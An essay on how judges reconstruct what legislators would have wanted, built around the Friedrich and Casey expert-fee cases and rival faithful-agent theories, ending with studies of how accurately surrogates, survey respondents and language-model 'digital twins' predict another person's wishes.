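With other statutes, better evidence would not help. If legislators chose vague words because they could not agree, a judge who asks what they would have said will find a different answer from each side. The same problem arises when there were several serious options and the outcome would have depended on the agenda or on a bargain over something else. Some supporters of the Sherman Act cared about low prices and others about small firms, so if a merger would lower prices and drive small firms out of business, the judge, not the legislature, chooses between the two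 aims.

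## What kind of agent a judge is

When the evidence of the legislators' wishes runs out, the judge still has to decide the case. Whether deciding without that evidence is a breach of duty or an ordinary part of the job depends on what judges owe the legislature. The usual American answer is that a judge is the legislature's faithful agent, bound to carry out its decisions, even those the judge disagrees with. Lawyers who accept this answer still disagree about imaginative reconstruction, because some think an agent should stick to the words of an order and others think an agent should work out what the person giving it wanted.

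### Two rival claims to fidelity

Federal judges hold office for life, and voters cannot remove them. Their power is easier to defend if they are carrying out decisions that elected legislators made. Barrett, then a law professor and now a Supreme Court justice, wrote in *Substantive Canons and Faithful Agency* (2010) that for most of the twentieth century the conventional view was that judges should be faithful agents of Congress. Purposivists and textualists both accepted this view but disagreed about how to be faithful. Purposivists follow what Congress presumably intended when the text seems to say something else. Textualists reply that awkward wording may have been needed to win somebody's vote, so a judge who smooths it out may undo the bargain that got the bill passed.

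Each side can accuse the other of disloyalty to the legislature. Brudney (2013), in *Faithful Agency Versus Ordinary Meaning Advocacy*, argues that textualist judges ignore their principal because Congress does not value dictionaries and gives the canons little weight. A judge who relies on them is therefore faithful to words and sentences detached from lawmaking. Brudney thinks legislative history suits a faithful agent best. Robert Katzmann, a federal appeals judge, defended committee reports on similar grounds in a 2014 book, since members of Congress and their staff use them to learn what a bill does.

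In *Why Does Congress Vote on Some Texts But Not Others?*, Manning (2016) responded to Katzmann by asking why Congress still voted only on bills, when committee reports are ready before the final vote and textualists had been attacking their use for three decades. He wonders whether the reports would pass if members had to vote on them. That is a fair challenge, but the reason may be practical. A vote on a report would invite amendments to every paragraph, and a legislature short of time might avoid that even if most members agreed with the report.

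### Breakdancers, a hospital and their experts

In the 1980s a group of breakdancers and other street performers sued Chicago over an ordinance that restricted their performances, and won. The trial judge ordered the city to pay nearly $42,000 towards the cost of the suit, including almost $10,000 for two experts, a police commissioner and the sociologist William Whyte. The Civil Rights Attorney's Fees Awards Act of 1976 allowed the winner of such a suit to recover "a reasonable attorney's fee as part of the costs", but did not mention experts. An older statute limited a witness's fee to $30 a day.

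In *Friedrich v. City of Chicago*, Posner (1989) upheld the award. The Supreme Court had recently held that an "attorney's fee" could include the work of paralegals, who are not attorneys. The city argued that a paralegal is more like an attorney than a sociologist is. Posner granted this, but replied that once a court has extended the term to people who are not attorneys, it cannot exclude experts merely because they are not attorneys. He also thought experts saved money in the same way as paralegals, because a lawyer who could not recover the cost of an expert would spend expensive hours trying to learn the subject.

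He then asked whether judges could be confident that Congress would have added experts if someone had pointed out the omission before the vote. His main evidence was the history of the Act. Until 1975, many federal judges ordered losing defendants to pay the legal expenses of people who sued in the public interest, sometimes including the expense of experts. The Supreme Court stopped the practice that year in a case about the Alaska pipeline, and Congress passed the 1976 Act in response. A Senate committee said the bill created "no startling new remedy". Posner concluded that Congress had restored the old power and used "attorney's fee" as a label for it.

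Posner gave little weight to the fact that some other statutes did mention experts. The five that a House committee had listed were all environmental laws, where the need for technical experts was obvious, and four of them copied the first. He said his decision completed the statute rather than enlarging it, and that he would have respected a hard-fought compromise if he had found one.

Posner also relied on the fact that he could think of no reason for leaving experts out, but he mentioned one near the end of his opinion. Making losing defendants pay, while usually sparing losing plaintiffs, may encourage too many lawsuits, and large bills for experts would add to the problem. He set this aside because the Supreme Court had already read the Act as favouring plaintiffs. A legislator could easily have accepted an Act that favoured plaintiffs and still been unwilling to make cities pay for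 consultants.

The same question reached the U.S. Supreme Court in *West Virginia University Hospitals, Inc. v. Casey* (1991). A hospital near the Pennsylvania border had successfully sued Pennsylvania officials over what they paid it for treating patients on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes. The hospital had spent more than $100,000 on an accounting firm and three doctors who specialised in hospital finance. The trial court found their work essential, and nobody disputed this.

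Justice Scalia, writing for six justices, refused to make Pennsylvania pay. He found at least 34 federal statutes that mentioned attorneys' fees and experts' fees separately, including one that Congress had passed just over a week before the 1976 Act. Courts had also treated the two as separate expenses. He explained the paralegal decision by noting that lawyers had traditionally included their assistants' work in their own hourly rates, but had never done this with experts. The Act was broader than the pre-1975 practice in some ways and narrower in others, so judges could not assume that Congress had restored every part of that practice.

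The hospital's last argument was that Congress had forgotten about experts. Scalia quoted Posner's opinion in *Friedrich* and rejected its method. When words are unclear, he said, judges should choose the meaning that fits best with the rest of the law, because their job is "to make sense rather than nonsense" of it. But when the words are clear, a judge has no more reason to think an earlier Congress forgot something than to think it "felt differently" from a later one. In his view, judges who blame forgetfulness do so because they prefer the later statute.

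Scalia had the stronger argument about language. His comparison is good evidence of how legislators usually referred to these expenses, but weak evidence of what the drafters of the 1976 Act wanted, since congressional committees do not reliably use words in the same way. His claim about forgetting goes too far, however, because a judge can sometimes tell an oversight from a choice by looking at what prompted a statute, as Posner tried to do. Scalia's deeper objection was that judges should not make the attempt once the words are clear, and evidence about 1976 cannot refute that.

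Everybody in the dispute claimed to be defending Congress. Posner had denied that his reading was "usurpation", Scalia said it was, and Justice Thurgood Marshall's dissent used the same word for Scalia's reading. Justice Stevens, also dissenting, compared the Act to a will that tells the executor to pay the dead person's debts but does not mention the estate's lawyer, which nobody would take to mean that the lawyer must work for nothing. He listed earlier decisions in which the Court had read a statute literally and Congress had then changed the law, and said only time would tell whether the majority had understood Congress correctly.

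### What Congress did eight months later

Congress responded with the Civil Rights Act of 1991, enacted that November. The Act let courts include expert fees in awards under two provisions listed in the U.S. Code's *Proceedings in vindication of civil rights* (2021). One gives people of all races equal rights to make contracts, and the other provides damages for deliberate discrimination at work. Congress also added the words "including expert fees" to the employment provisions of Title VII. But it did not extend the change to suits under section 1983, the general law for suing state and local officials who violate federal rights, which both the breakdancers and the hospital had used.

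The performers therefore lost most of their money for experts. The Supreme Court sent their case back to be reconsidered, and in the later order in *Friedrich v. City of Chicago* both sides agreed that the appeals court should cancel the award of witness fees above $30 a day. The same rule still applies. In December, Griffin (2025), in *HRT Enterprises v. City of Detroit*, struck out $40,906.25 in expert fees that a trial judge had awarded to a property owner who sued Detroit for taking its property. Griffin reasoned that the trial judge could not add section 1983 to the civil rights laws Congress had named.

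The argument from omission is much stronger here than in most cases. The drafters of 1991 were responding to *Casey*, a section 1983 case, so they almost certainly knew that such suits existed. They may have left those suits out to spare state and local governments the expense, or because the bill was mainly about discrimination at work and nobody wanted to complicate it.

Neither explanation shows what the Congress of 1976 would have said. Stevens was right that Congress would object to the decision, but it objected only in part. A supporter of Posner can say that legislators added experts as soon as a court drew their attention to them, while a supporter of Scalia can say that they looked at the exact question in *Friedrich* and left the answer as it was. Both are describing a different legislature that was bargaining over a different bill fifteen years later. Before the amendment existed,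 Scalia wrote that even if Congress changed the law to match the dissent, that would not prove the majority wrong, because the will of Congress that mattered was the one "expressed and fixed in a particular enactment".

### Easterbrook's honest agent and Calabresi's reply

Easterbrook used *Casey* to defend the view that judges should be honest agents of the Congress that passed the statute, not the current one. (He dated the fee provision to 1871, when Congress passed the law that became section 1983, but it was actually passed a century later.) He sees life tenure as part of a trade in which judges get protection from current public opinion so that they can be faithful to rules made in the past.

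His first reason is that, under the Constitution, a rule becomes law only if both houses pass the same text and the President signs it or Congress overrides a veto. Even a perfectly accurate poll of legislators would not meet these requirements. Congress also passes laws in packages. The 1991 Act reversed several decisions that had favoured employers, but those changes could not have passed without others that limited damages and reversed some decisions that had favoured workers. Someone predicting in 1990 how Congress would vote on expert fees alone would have been predicting a vote that was never likely to happen.

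Easterbrook adds that judges are bad at such predictions. In 1977 the Supreme Court held that only direct buyers could sue companies for fixing prices, so if steelmakers conspired, a carmaker could sue but its customers could not. Justice William Brennan, dissenting, was sure that Congress would soon allow the customers to sue, but thirty-three years later it still had not. Easterbrook suspects that when a judge is confident Congress will enact something, it is usually because the judge favours it. He thinks judges must be even worse at guessing the views of people who died fifty years ago.

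That last step is doubtful, because Brennan had to predict whether Congress would pass a bill, while Posner's judge has to work out only what legislators would have preferred in a single case. That was easy enough in *Cabell*.

Easterbrook's own test case is *Logan v. United States*. Federal law gives longer sentences to people caught with guns who have enough earlier convictions, but it ignores a conviction if the person "has had civil rights restored". Wisconsin takes away felons' rights to vote, hold office and sit on juries, and may later restore them. People convicted of lesser crimes never lose these rights, so they can't have them restored. Read literally, the law could punish someone with a minor record more heavily than someone with a serious one. A federal appeals court in Boston had decided that Congress must have overlooked this and, if it had noticed, would have treated people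 who never lost their rights like those who regained them. Easterbrook's court disagreed, and the Supreme Court affirmed its decision in 2007 because the justices thought the law's words were clear.

Easterbrook points out that Congress dealt with the problem directly in a neighbouring provision on domestic violence. There, the restoration of rights counts only if the state had taken them away, which is the opposite of what the Boston judges had imagined. This is a reason to doubt that the method is reliable. But Congress wrote the disputed words in 1986 and the domestic violence provision in 1996, so Easterbrook was using one Congress as evidence of what another wanted. Legislators trying to keep guns from violent partners may also have been stricter than those who wrote the general rule.

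Easterbrook accepts that literal obedience is sometimes wrong. Posner had described a secretary told to cancel lunch with one person when the calendar shows lunch with another. A good secretary does not follow the instruction blindly, and neither does a platoon commander with a garbled order. Easterbrook answers that these agents serve one living person with one objective, who can correct or dismiss them, while a statute has many authors with conflicting aims, and they leave office. A statute also governs strangers who need to know in advance what it requires.

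Judge Guido Calabresi answered him in the same journal with *Being Honest About Being Honest Agents*. He accepted that a judge interpreting a statute should be an honest agent of the enacting legislature, but denied that this meant relying on words alone, since words mean little outside their context. "You should have passed, dummy" means one thing at a bridge table and another at half-time in the Super Bowl. Calabresi compared strict textualism to the gold standard, which he said appeals to people who would rather have a mindless rule than trust anyone's judgment. Dishonest judges can manipulate words too, so strict textualism may only give them power, just as the gold standard may only give power to whoever controls the gold mines.

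Calabresi was cautious about imaginative reconstruction. If the legislators had not thought about an issue, he said, a judge only sometimes has a pretty good idea of what they would have done. He also distinguished interpretation from what he called construction, in which judges openly do something other than interpret, such as reading a statute narrowly to avoid a constitutional problem. Easterbrook had said it would be insane to let people revise the law if voters cannot remove them. Calabresi replied that every American state had done it. After independence, the states adopted the common law of England, by statute or in their constitutions, and gave judges the power to update it.

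That is a good answer to the word "insane", but Calabresi admitted that it does not authorise judges to update other statutes without a similar grant of power. His distinction also doesn't settle whether Posner was interpreting the statute in *Friedrich*, which depends on whether he had found out what Congress wanted. If he had only found a sensible addition to the statute, he was doing construction and, on Calabresi's view, should have said so.

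### A dispute about the founders

Article III of the Constitution gives federal courts "the judicial Power" but does not specify how they should read statutes. In 2001 William Eskridge and John Manning published rival histories of the phrase, which Barrett summarises. Eskridge showed that English judges, and American judges in the early years of independence, relied on the equity of a statute to extend or narrow it. He argued that the founders would have understood judicial power to include this practice. On his account, judges carry out the legislature's directions but are also "partners in the enterprise of law elaboration", because courts and legislatures both ultimately serve the people.

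Manning conceded much of the evidence about English practice and the first American judges. But he argued that the practice did not suit the new Constitution, which separated judges from legislators much more sharply than England had. The Constitution also made laws hard to pass, which let a minority demand concessions in return for its support, and judges who adjusted the result afterwards could take those concessions away. According to Manning, the federal courts recognised this under Chief Justice John Marshall and largely gave up the equity of the statute, although some still used it in the mid-nineteenth century.

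Work by later historians suggests that both accounts are too simple. Peterson complains that modern scholarship has portrayed Marshall as both a strict textualist and a pragmatic purposivist. She thinks historians should study the founders' debates about interpretation in the terms of the time. Basile, writing in May 2026, finds that the first full theories giving priority to the enacted text appeared only between the 1830s and the 1850s. Their authors were lawyers who saw themselves as modernisers and were trying to strengthen the courts. The New York lawyer Theodore Sedgwick wanted judges to strike down unconstitutional laws, and needed rules of interpretation to reassure people that judges could do this objectively. Alexis de Tocqueville, who admired Sedgwick's book, observed that English judges evaded unfair laws by reading them flexibly but never openly refused to apply them.

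Basile's history counts against the claim, made by some textualists, that their method came from the founders and was always meant to restrain judges. It does not refute Manning's argument about compromise, which depends on how Congress passes laws and would be just as good if nobody had thought of it before 1840. Eskridge's evidence gives Posner little direct support, because some of the judges who applied the equity of a statute were looking for the fairest result, while Posner's judge has to follow the enacting legislators even when they were unfair.

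### A servant sent for soup meat

Basile discusses an 1839 treatise by Francis Lieber, a Prussian who had emigrated to the United States. It contains a well-known example of an agent at work. A housekeeper gives a servant money and tells him to fetch some soup meat. The servant understands that the money is for the meat and is not a present. He knows he should go to a convenient butcher, buy the kind of meat the household normally uses for soup, and bring back the change. The housekeeper said none of this, but the servant could not carry out the order without understanding it. Lieber thought common sense and good faith supplied what the order left out.

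When the housekeeper gave the order, she meant the servant to return the change, even if she was not thinking about it, just as the parent in Wittgenstein's example meant to exclude gambling. So imaginative reconstruction is not needed to explain why he returns it. Textualists can accept all of this, because any competent listener would understand the order the same way.

Eskridge used the example in his work on dynamic interpretation, the view that the meaning of a statute can properly change as society does. In his version, the servant is in a continuing relationship with his employer and has standing orders that must still work when circumstances change. Suppose the housekeeper tells the servant to buy soup meat every Monday and then goes abroad. If the butcher closes for a holiday, the servant should obviously buy the meat on Tuesday. If a doctor tells the family to stop eating beef,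 the servant should probably buy chicken, because no sensible employer would want him to keep buying beef.

The example becomes harder if the housekeeper retires and her successor never mentions the order. A servant in a continuing relationship with the household would consider what the new housekeeper wants, while an agent faithful to the person who gave the order would ask what the old housekeeper would have said about the doctor's advice. Posner's 1983 method required the second approach, whereas Eskridge's judge also gives weight to the present legislature and present values. Easterbrook objects that judges have no such continuing relationship, since the legislators who enacted the statute are gone and their successors can change it only by passing a new law.

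Both descriptions are incomplete. Congress is a permanent institution that expects courts to apply its old statutes sensibly, so its relationship with them continues in a way. But a servant who buys chicken by mistake will be corrected at dinner, and the mistake affects only one meal. Congress may take decades to correct a court, and in the meantime other people, such as the taxpayers of Chicago, bear the consequences.

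### Junior partners

Daniel Meltzer, a Harvard law professor, wanted judges to have more freedom than Easterbrook allows and less than Eskridge does. Fallon (2016) explains this position in *On Viewing the Courts as Junior Partners of Congress in Statutory Interpretation*. He and Meltzer had developed it in an article on habeas corpus, the procedure for challenging unlawful detention, where they defended the Supreme Court for adapting old habeas statutes to claims that Congress had not foreseen. On this view, judges are like junior partners in a firm, who can use initiative but do not set its policy. Judges must enforce whatever Congress has actually decided, and its words and aims limit what they may do. In an unforeseen case, they should assume that Congress would have wanted them to apply the statute with good sense, unless there is evidence to the contrary.

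Meltzer's reasons were practical. Congress has little time and limited foresight, and American parties lack the discipline that allows a parliamentary government to amend a defective law quickly. His last article concerned federal statutes with no provision on whether they displace state rules on the same subject. Somebody has to decide which state rules remain in force, and he thought judges could not do so sensibly without considering each federal statute's purpose. According to Fallon, Meltzer saw courts as trusted agents, while textualists see them as distrusted ones.

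Meltzer's approach is close to imaginative reconstruction, but his judge has an easier question to answer. In *Friedrich*, Posner had to predict what Congress would have said about expert fees, whereas Meltzer's judge needs to know only that Congress would have wanted help, and can then work out a reasonable answer. That assumption may be wrong, since the congressional staff whom Gluck and Bressman interviewed mostly did not regard courts as welcome partners. Meltzer could reply that legislators who dislike judicial help would dislike the results of having none even more, but that is a judgment about what is good for Congress, and legislators might not share it.

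### Editors of the law

In *Statutory Interpretation as Contestatory Democracy* (2013), Staszewski thinks the idea that judges are agents is itself flawed. An agent needs instructions, but language is often ambiguous and legislators foresee little. Congress has also handed much of its policymaking to government agencies. Political scientists have questioned whether voters can hold legislators to account for their decisions, which weakens the democratic argument for obeying legislators. Staszewski is also dissatisfied with the rival idea of judges as partners, because many people consider it undemocratic and its defenders have not fully answered that objection.

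Staszewski's solution comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are free when nobody has arbitrary power over them. Elections protect the majority from an indifferent government, but a government can win them and still ignore a minority, so people also need a way to challenge decisions before an impartial body. Pettit says elections make citizens the indirect authors of the law, while the power to challenge decisions makes them its editors. Staszewski gives courts the editing role. If Congress has explicitly settled a question, a judge should normally respect the answer. If it has not, the judge should ask whether an agency made a reasoned decision that took account of the people affected, and should play a larger part when no agency has done so.

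The theory explains why someone who lost in Congress should still get a hearing, which the idea of a faithful agent does not explain well. But it would not have determined the result in *Casey*. No agency was involved, and the hospital had an interest in recovering its costs, as Pennsylvania's taxpayers did in not paying them. A judge could have given a reasoned explanation for either result. A judge who writes part of the text also has more power than the word "editor" suggests, and citizens who object to the edit cannot vote the judge out.

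The Supreme Court moved the other way in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). A fisheries statute allowed the government to put observers on fishing boats but did not specify whether herring crews had to pay for them. Under the *Chevron* doctrine, judges had accepted the agency's view that they did. The Court overruled *Chevron* and told judges to interpret statutes independently and "effectuate the will of Congress", which is how a faithful agent's job is usually described. The ruling also leaves less room for the deference to agencies that Staszewski's theory would often support.

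The decision makes imaginative reconstruction more important in one respect. The Court accepted that Congress may still give an agency discretion, in which case the judge enforces the limits of the grant. If a statute does not clearly say who should settle an unforeseen case, a judge now has to decide whether Congress would have wanted the agency to do it. But the Court also insisted that every statute has a single best meaning, whereas Posner thought that judges would sometimes look for the legislature's answer and find none.

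### Rules that pull against fidelity

Even textualist judges do not always behave as agents of Congress. Barrett studied substantive canons, which favour a particular value rather than help determine what words mean. One requires judges to read an unclear criminal statute in the defendant's favour. Another requires them to avoid a reading that would raise a serious constitutional question, even if it is the most natural one. A third requires Congress to speak clearly before anyone can sue a government.

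Suppose a criminal statute is ambiguous and the evidence suggests, by a modest margin, that the legislators would have wanted to punish the defendant. A judge using imaginative reconstruction would convict. A judge who follows the rule of lenity would acquit, and most lawyers would approve, because they think people should not go to prison under an unclear law. The second judge has put fairness ahead of the best estimate of what the legislature wanted.

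Some textualists excuse these canons because they are so old that legislators now write with them in mind, but Barrett was not convinced. If early judges had the power to invent such rules, she saw no reason why later judges should have lost it. If early judges never had that power, the age of the rules does not explain why faithful agents may keep using them. Her research also complicates Manning's history, because it shows that throughout the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, federal judges who disclaimed any general power to correct statutes still strained the statutes' words to protect particular values.

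Barrett's tentative solution starts from judicial review. Judges must prefer the Constitution to a statute that conflicts with it, so they already have a duty that can override their duty to Congress. She suggested that they may therefore stretch a statute's words towards constitutional values, but not beyond what the words can mean. This would justify some canons but not others. It would not help Posner, since nothing in the Constitution favours paying for experts.

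### How much "faithful" settles

The Notice & Comment post *Faithful agent theories of interpretation* points out that estate agents and attorneys are both agents but have different powers. A seller may allow an estate agent to show the house and pass on offers, but not to accept one. A trial lawyer decides which questions to put to a witness without consulting the client each time. Both can be faithful, so calling judges agents does not settle how much they may decide for themselves.

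A private principal usually decides how much discretion an agent has. A seller who wants an estate agent to accept any offer above a certain price can say so in the contract. Congress seldom gives judges comparable instructions, and judges disagree about whether the Constitution does. Scalia thought the Constitution confined judges to a statute's clear words, while Posner thought that completing an unfinished statute was ordinary interpretation. Calling either judge unfaithful therefore assumes an answer to that constitutional question.

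The word "agent" does exclude some conduct. A judge who finds that Congress deliberately left out expert fees, and awards them anyway because civil rights suits deserve support, is no longer its agent. Posner accepted this in *Friedrich* when he said he would have enforced a compromise had he found one. In *Hively* he openly stopped claiming to be an obedient servant of the Congress that passed the statute before him.

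A principal's reasonable expectations also matter. In 1940 the Supreme Court had said that it would follow a statute's purpose over its literal words when the two were plainly at odds, so legislators who voted for the fee statute in 1976 could reasonably have thought that judges would fill small gaps in it. Those who amended it in 1991 had just read *Casey* and knew that they would have to name each expense they wanted to cover. A judge who fills a gap in the 1976 statute may therefore be doing what Congress expected, but one who adds section 1983 to the 1991 amendment would be ignoring a list that Congress had good reason to write carefully.

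## How accurately people and models predict another person's wishes

A judge who uses imaginative reconstruction must predict what other people would have said, and nobody can check the prediction. Relatives who make medical decisions for patients face a similar task, but researchers can check the relatives' predictions by asking the patients. Other experiments have tested how people read a vague instruction, how much readers attribute their own preferences to lawmakers, and whether language models can answer as a particular person would.

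### Relatives who decide for patients

When a patient is too ill to choose a treatment, doctors usually turn to a surrogate, either someone the patient named or the next of kin. Under the rule of "substituted judgment", the surrogate must choose what the patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this rule into a counterfactual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that doctors should act on the answer. Imaginative reconstruction has the same two parts, but research on surrogates tests only answers to the counterfactual question.

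Researchers cannot question an unconscious patient, so they describe hypothetical illnesses to people who can still answer. In one scenario, a stroke has left the patient in a coma and dependent on a breathing machine, with little hope of recovery. The patient says whether they would want doctors to try to restart their heart if it stopped, and the surrogate separately predicts the answer.

David Shalowitz and colleagues combined 16 studies of this kind in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006). The studies covered 151 scenarios, 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and 19,526 pairs of answers. Surrogates correctly predicted the patient's wishes 68 per cent of the time. Surrogates the patients had chosen were no more accurate than next of kin, and surrogates who had discussed the patient's wishes beforehand were no more accurate than those who had not.

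A newer review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, found a similar median of 71 per cent, with results ranging from 33 to 100 per cent. It includes some evidence from two small studies that talking helps. In a 1994 study of 50 pairs, surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were considerably more accurate, and in a 1997 study of 60 pairs, surrogates did better after listening to the patient talk about values with a researcher. But *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, cites research in which discussion only made surrogates less likely to say that they did not know, so conversations may make surrogates more confident without making them more accurate.

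### How well would a stranger do?

A score of 68 per cent is better than a coin toss, but a coin toss is a poor comparison when most people want the same thing. In the first scenario of a study of emergency stroke treatment, also called *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 patients chose between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment. Their surrogates predicted the choice with 96 per cent accuracy. But 195 of the patients wanted the drug, so predicting that every patient would choose it would have been right 97.5 per cent of the time.

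The researchers therefore also calculated kappa, which adjusts for the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For the clot-dissolving drug, kappa was only 0.18. In another scenario, surrogates predicted whether the patient would join an adaptive trial, in which the odds of getting each treatment change as results come in. Their predictions were evenly split and kappa was −0.02, so they showed no knowledge of the individual patients.

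In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) compared surrogates' predictions with those of a rule based on opinion surveys, using the same rule for every patient. It predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if they had at least a 1 per cent chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. The rule was right in 78.5 per cent of cases, and surrogates facing the same scenarios were right in 78.4 per cent.

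The comparison is only approximate. Many scenarios described recovery only as "unlikely", so the researchers had to decide how the rule applied to them. They also had to leave out scenarios for which they had no survey evidence. Surrogates scored 78 per cent on the remaining scenarios, compared with 68 per cent overall. The researchers suspected that this was because the remaining scenarios were easier, since most people have some idea of what a coma or resuscitation involves. Still, surrogates who knew the patient were not measurably more accurate than a simple rule based on what most Americans want.

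The same is true of the easiest legal cases, such as *Cabell*, which a judge can decide without knowing anything about the individual legislators. In *Fishgold*, the legislators might well have disagreed, so a judge would need detailed knowledge of them to predict the result. The medical studies suggest that people use such knowledge badly, even about their own spouses.

### When surrogates answer for themselves

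*Do Older Adults Know Their Spouses’ End-of-Life Treatment Preferences?* (2007) found that people misreported their spouse's wishes 13 per cent of the time in a scenario involving mental decline and 26 per cent of the time in one involving physical pain. They tended to attribute their own preferences to the spouse, whether or not the couple had discussed the subject and whether or not the spouse had legally appointed them to decide.

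One's own preference can be a reasonable guide to another person's. If eight couples in ten agree about a treatment, a woman who assumes that her husband wants what she wants has an 80 per cent chance of being right. But she will be wrong whenever they disagree, which is when the rule of substituted judgment matters most. Hand warned judges that they might make the same mistake by substituting what they themselves thought right. The danger should be greater when judges have less in common with the legislators. A judge in 1946 had lived through the same events as the Congress of 1940, but a judge today shares much less with the Pennsylvania legislature of 1867.

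Trying to follow another person's wishes can help people predict them, but their own wishes still influence them. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate’s decision-making is inadequate* cites a review in which relatives predicted better when researchers specifically told them to use substituted judgment, which means deciding as the patient would. In *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, people believed they should respect their partner's wishes but could not entirely put their own aside.

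People who correctly predict another person's choice may still choose differently on that person's behalf. *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard* summarises research finding that people expect others to take about the same risks as they would, but take fewer risks for another person than for themselves. In medicine, they tend to choose the option most likely to keep the patient alive. A surrogate can therefore correctly predict that a patient would refuse an operation and still consent to it. A judge might similarly know what a harsh legislature would have wanted and hesitate to order it.

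The 68 per cent figure is for surrogates, so it does not measure how often judges are right. Judges have written records and opposing lawyers to correct them, but surrogates have usually known the patient for years and have only one person's wishes to predict. The more useful lesson for courts is that a confident prediction may be little more than a mix of common opinion and the predictor's own preferences.

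### The babysitter and the amusement park

Surrogates often have no instruction from the patient, whereas judges, officials and AI agents usually have one and must decide how far it extends. In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a government plan to cancel student loans. Justice Barrett, concurring, defended the major questions doctrine, under which a government agency needs clear authority from Congress before it takes action of great political or economic importance. She imagined a parent who hands a babysitter a credit card and says to make sure the children have fun. The babysitter takes them on an overnight trip to an out-of-town amusement park. The trip fits the literal instruction, but Barrett thought common sense would limit it to more ordinary treats unless the parent had indicated otherwise.

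Tobia, Walters and Slocum (2024), in *Major Questions, Common Sense?*, surveyed 475 people in the United States. Each read about a parent who left for the weekend after telling a babysitter, "Use this credit card to make sure the kids have fun this weekend", and then read one of five endings. Participants said whether the babysitter had followed or violated the instruction, and rated the babysitter's response from 1 (completely unreasonable) to 7 (completely reasonable). The researchers later repeated the survey with 445 other people.

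| What the babysitter did | Said it violated the instruction, first survey | Second survey | Average reasonableness, first survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought pizza and ice cream and rented a film for everyone | 0% | 0% | 6.84 |
| Played cards with the children and did not use the credit card | 49% | 30% | 5.83 |
| Took them to an amusement park and a hotel | 8% | 8% | 4.68 |
| Rented a film that only the babysitter watched | 89% | 81% | 3.32 |
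| Hired an entertainer who brought a live alligator to the house | 10% | 21% | 3.12 |

Most people thought that the trip followed the instruction. In the second survey, only 7 per cent of parents and 10 per cent of people who had hired a babysitter thought that the trip violated it. Blackman had argued the opposite on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, saying that parents usually give babysitters fairly specific directions and that a road trip with a hotel stay would need express permission.

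The answers depended partly on the question. 92 per cent said the babysitter had followed the instruction, 85 per cent said the instruction authorised the trip, and only 57 per cent said an ordinary person would understand it to allow the trip. Tobia and colleagues added the last two questions in response to Ilan Wurman, a defender of the doctrine. Wurman had also suggested asking whether the parent intended the instruction to include such a trip, but Tobia and colleagues did not report asking that. Of Wurman's questions, this one is the closest to imaginative reconstruction. Without it, the survey is much better evidence of what people think the words allow than of what they think the parent would have wanted.

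The reasonableness ratings give some idea of how people might have answered. Nine in ten people in the first survey said that hiring the alligator entertainer followed the instruction, but they gave it the lowest average rating. People judged whether an action broke the instruction more by the instruction's literal meaning than by its purpose, but their reasonableness ratings were closely linked to its purpose. An AI agent could therefore follow the words of a request and still do something its user would think absurd.

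The survey may also have encouraged lenient answers. Every story ended with the children having fun, nobody was hurt, and respondents did not have to pay for the hotel. A parent who came home to an empty house might have judged the trip more severely. A surprisingly large minority thought the babysitter who played cards broke the instruction by leaving the credit card unused, even though the children enjoyed themselves, so people may fault an agent for doing too little as well as too much.

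### What students thought the drafters wanted

Farnsworth, Guzior and Malani's experiment with law students, described earlier, measured how closely people's readings of unclear statutes followed the outcomes they preferred. The cases included *Casey*, the dispute over experts' fees. The students rated both their policy preference and their reading on a four-point scale from one side of the dispute to the other. A one-point difference in preference went with about a half-point difference in reading when they were asked what the drafters intended, but only about a quarter-point when they were asked what ordinary readers would think. The results give some support to Scalia's suspicion of judges who say that Congress forgot something, but they give just as much reason to suspect judges who rely on their own sense of the ordinary meaning.

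Farnsworth and colleagues varied the order of the questions between cases. The order made no difference, so students were not simply sticking to a preference they had just stated. In earlier surveys, they tested students at the start and end of their first year and found no significant change.

But the students did not attribute all their own views to the drafters. One case involved a law against "knowingly" shipping child pornography and a man who said he had not known that a performer in a film he sold was under age. Of the students who mildly preferred that he win, 79 per cent thought the ordinary meaning of the words favoured him, but only 42 per cent thought the drafters' intent did. Like Hand in *Fishgold*, they could imagine legislators whose outlook differed from their own. Students who favoured the government showed no similar shift.

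These students imagined legislators as different from themselves, but they may have relied on an inaccurate stereotype of legislators as eager to send people to prison. The surrogate studies can detect such a mistake because the patient also answers the question, but nobody knows what the drafters of this law would have said about the seller. The experiment can therefore measure how far people's answers follow their own preferences, but not how often the answers are right.

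### Models that answer as a particular person

In this research, a digital twin is a language model that uses a person's earlier answers or interviews to predict how they would answer new questions. Researchers test it on questions the person has already answered but the model has not seen. People sometimes change their answers, so many researchers compare the model's accuracy with the person's consistency. If someone repeats 80 per cent of their answers two weeks later and the model predicts 64 per cent correctly, its adjusted score is 64 divided by 80, or 0.80.

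*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes work by Park and colleagues in which models using interviews and survey answers scored 0.86 on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. Models that had only demographic facts about each person scored 0.74, so the additional information helped. The adjusted score was lower, at 0.66, on economic games, which test how people behave with money instead of asking for their opinions.

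*Twin-2K-500* (2025) tested the idea with more than 2,000 people who had each answered over 500 questions. Its twins predicted people's answers to further questions with 71.7 per cent accuracy, which was 87.7 per cent of the accuracy people achieved when repeating their own earlier answers. Those figures imply that people were consistent about 82 per cent of the time. Accuracy stayed in a similar range across more than a dozen variations, including different models and formats.

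These scores look less impressive when compared with predictions from demographics alone. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), twins with a full record of someone's hundreds of answers had an average accuracy of 0.748, compared with 0.746 for twins that had only demographic information and 0.629 for random answers. The difference between the two kinds of twins was not statistically significant. The full record did help the model somewhat in predicting who would give higher or lower answers than others, although the correlation remained modest. The twins' answers also varied less than real people's.

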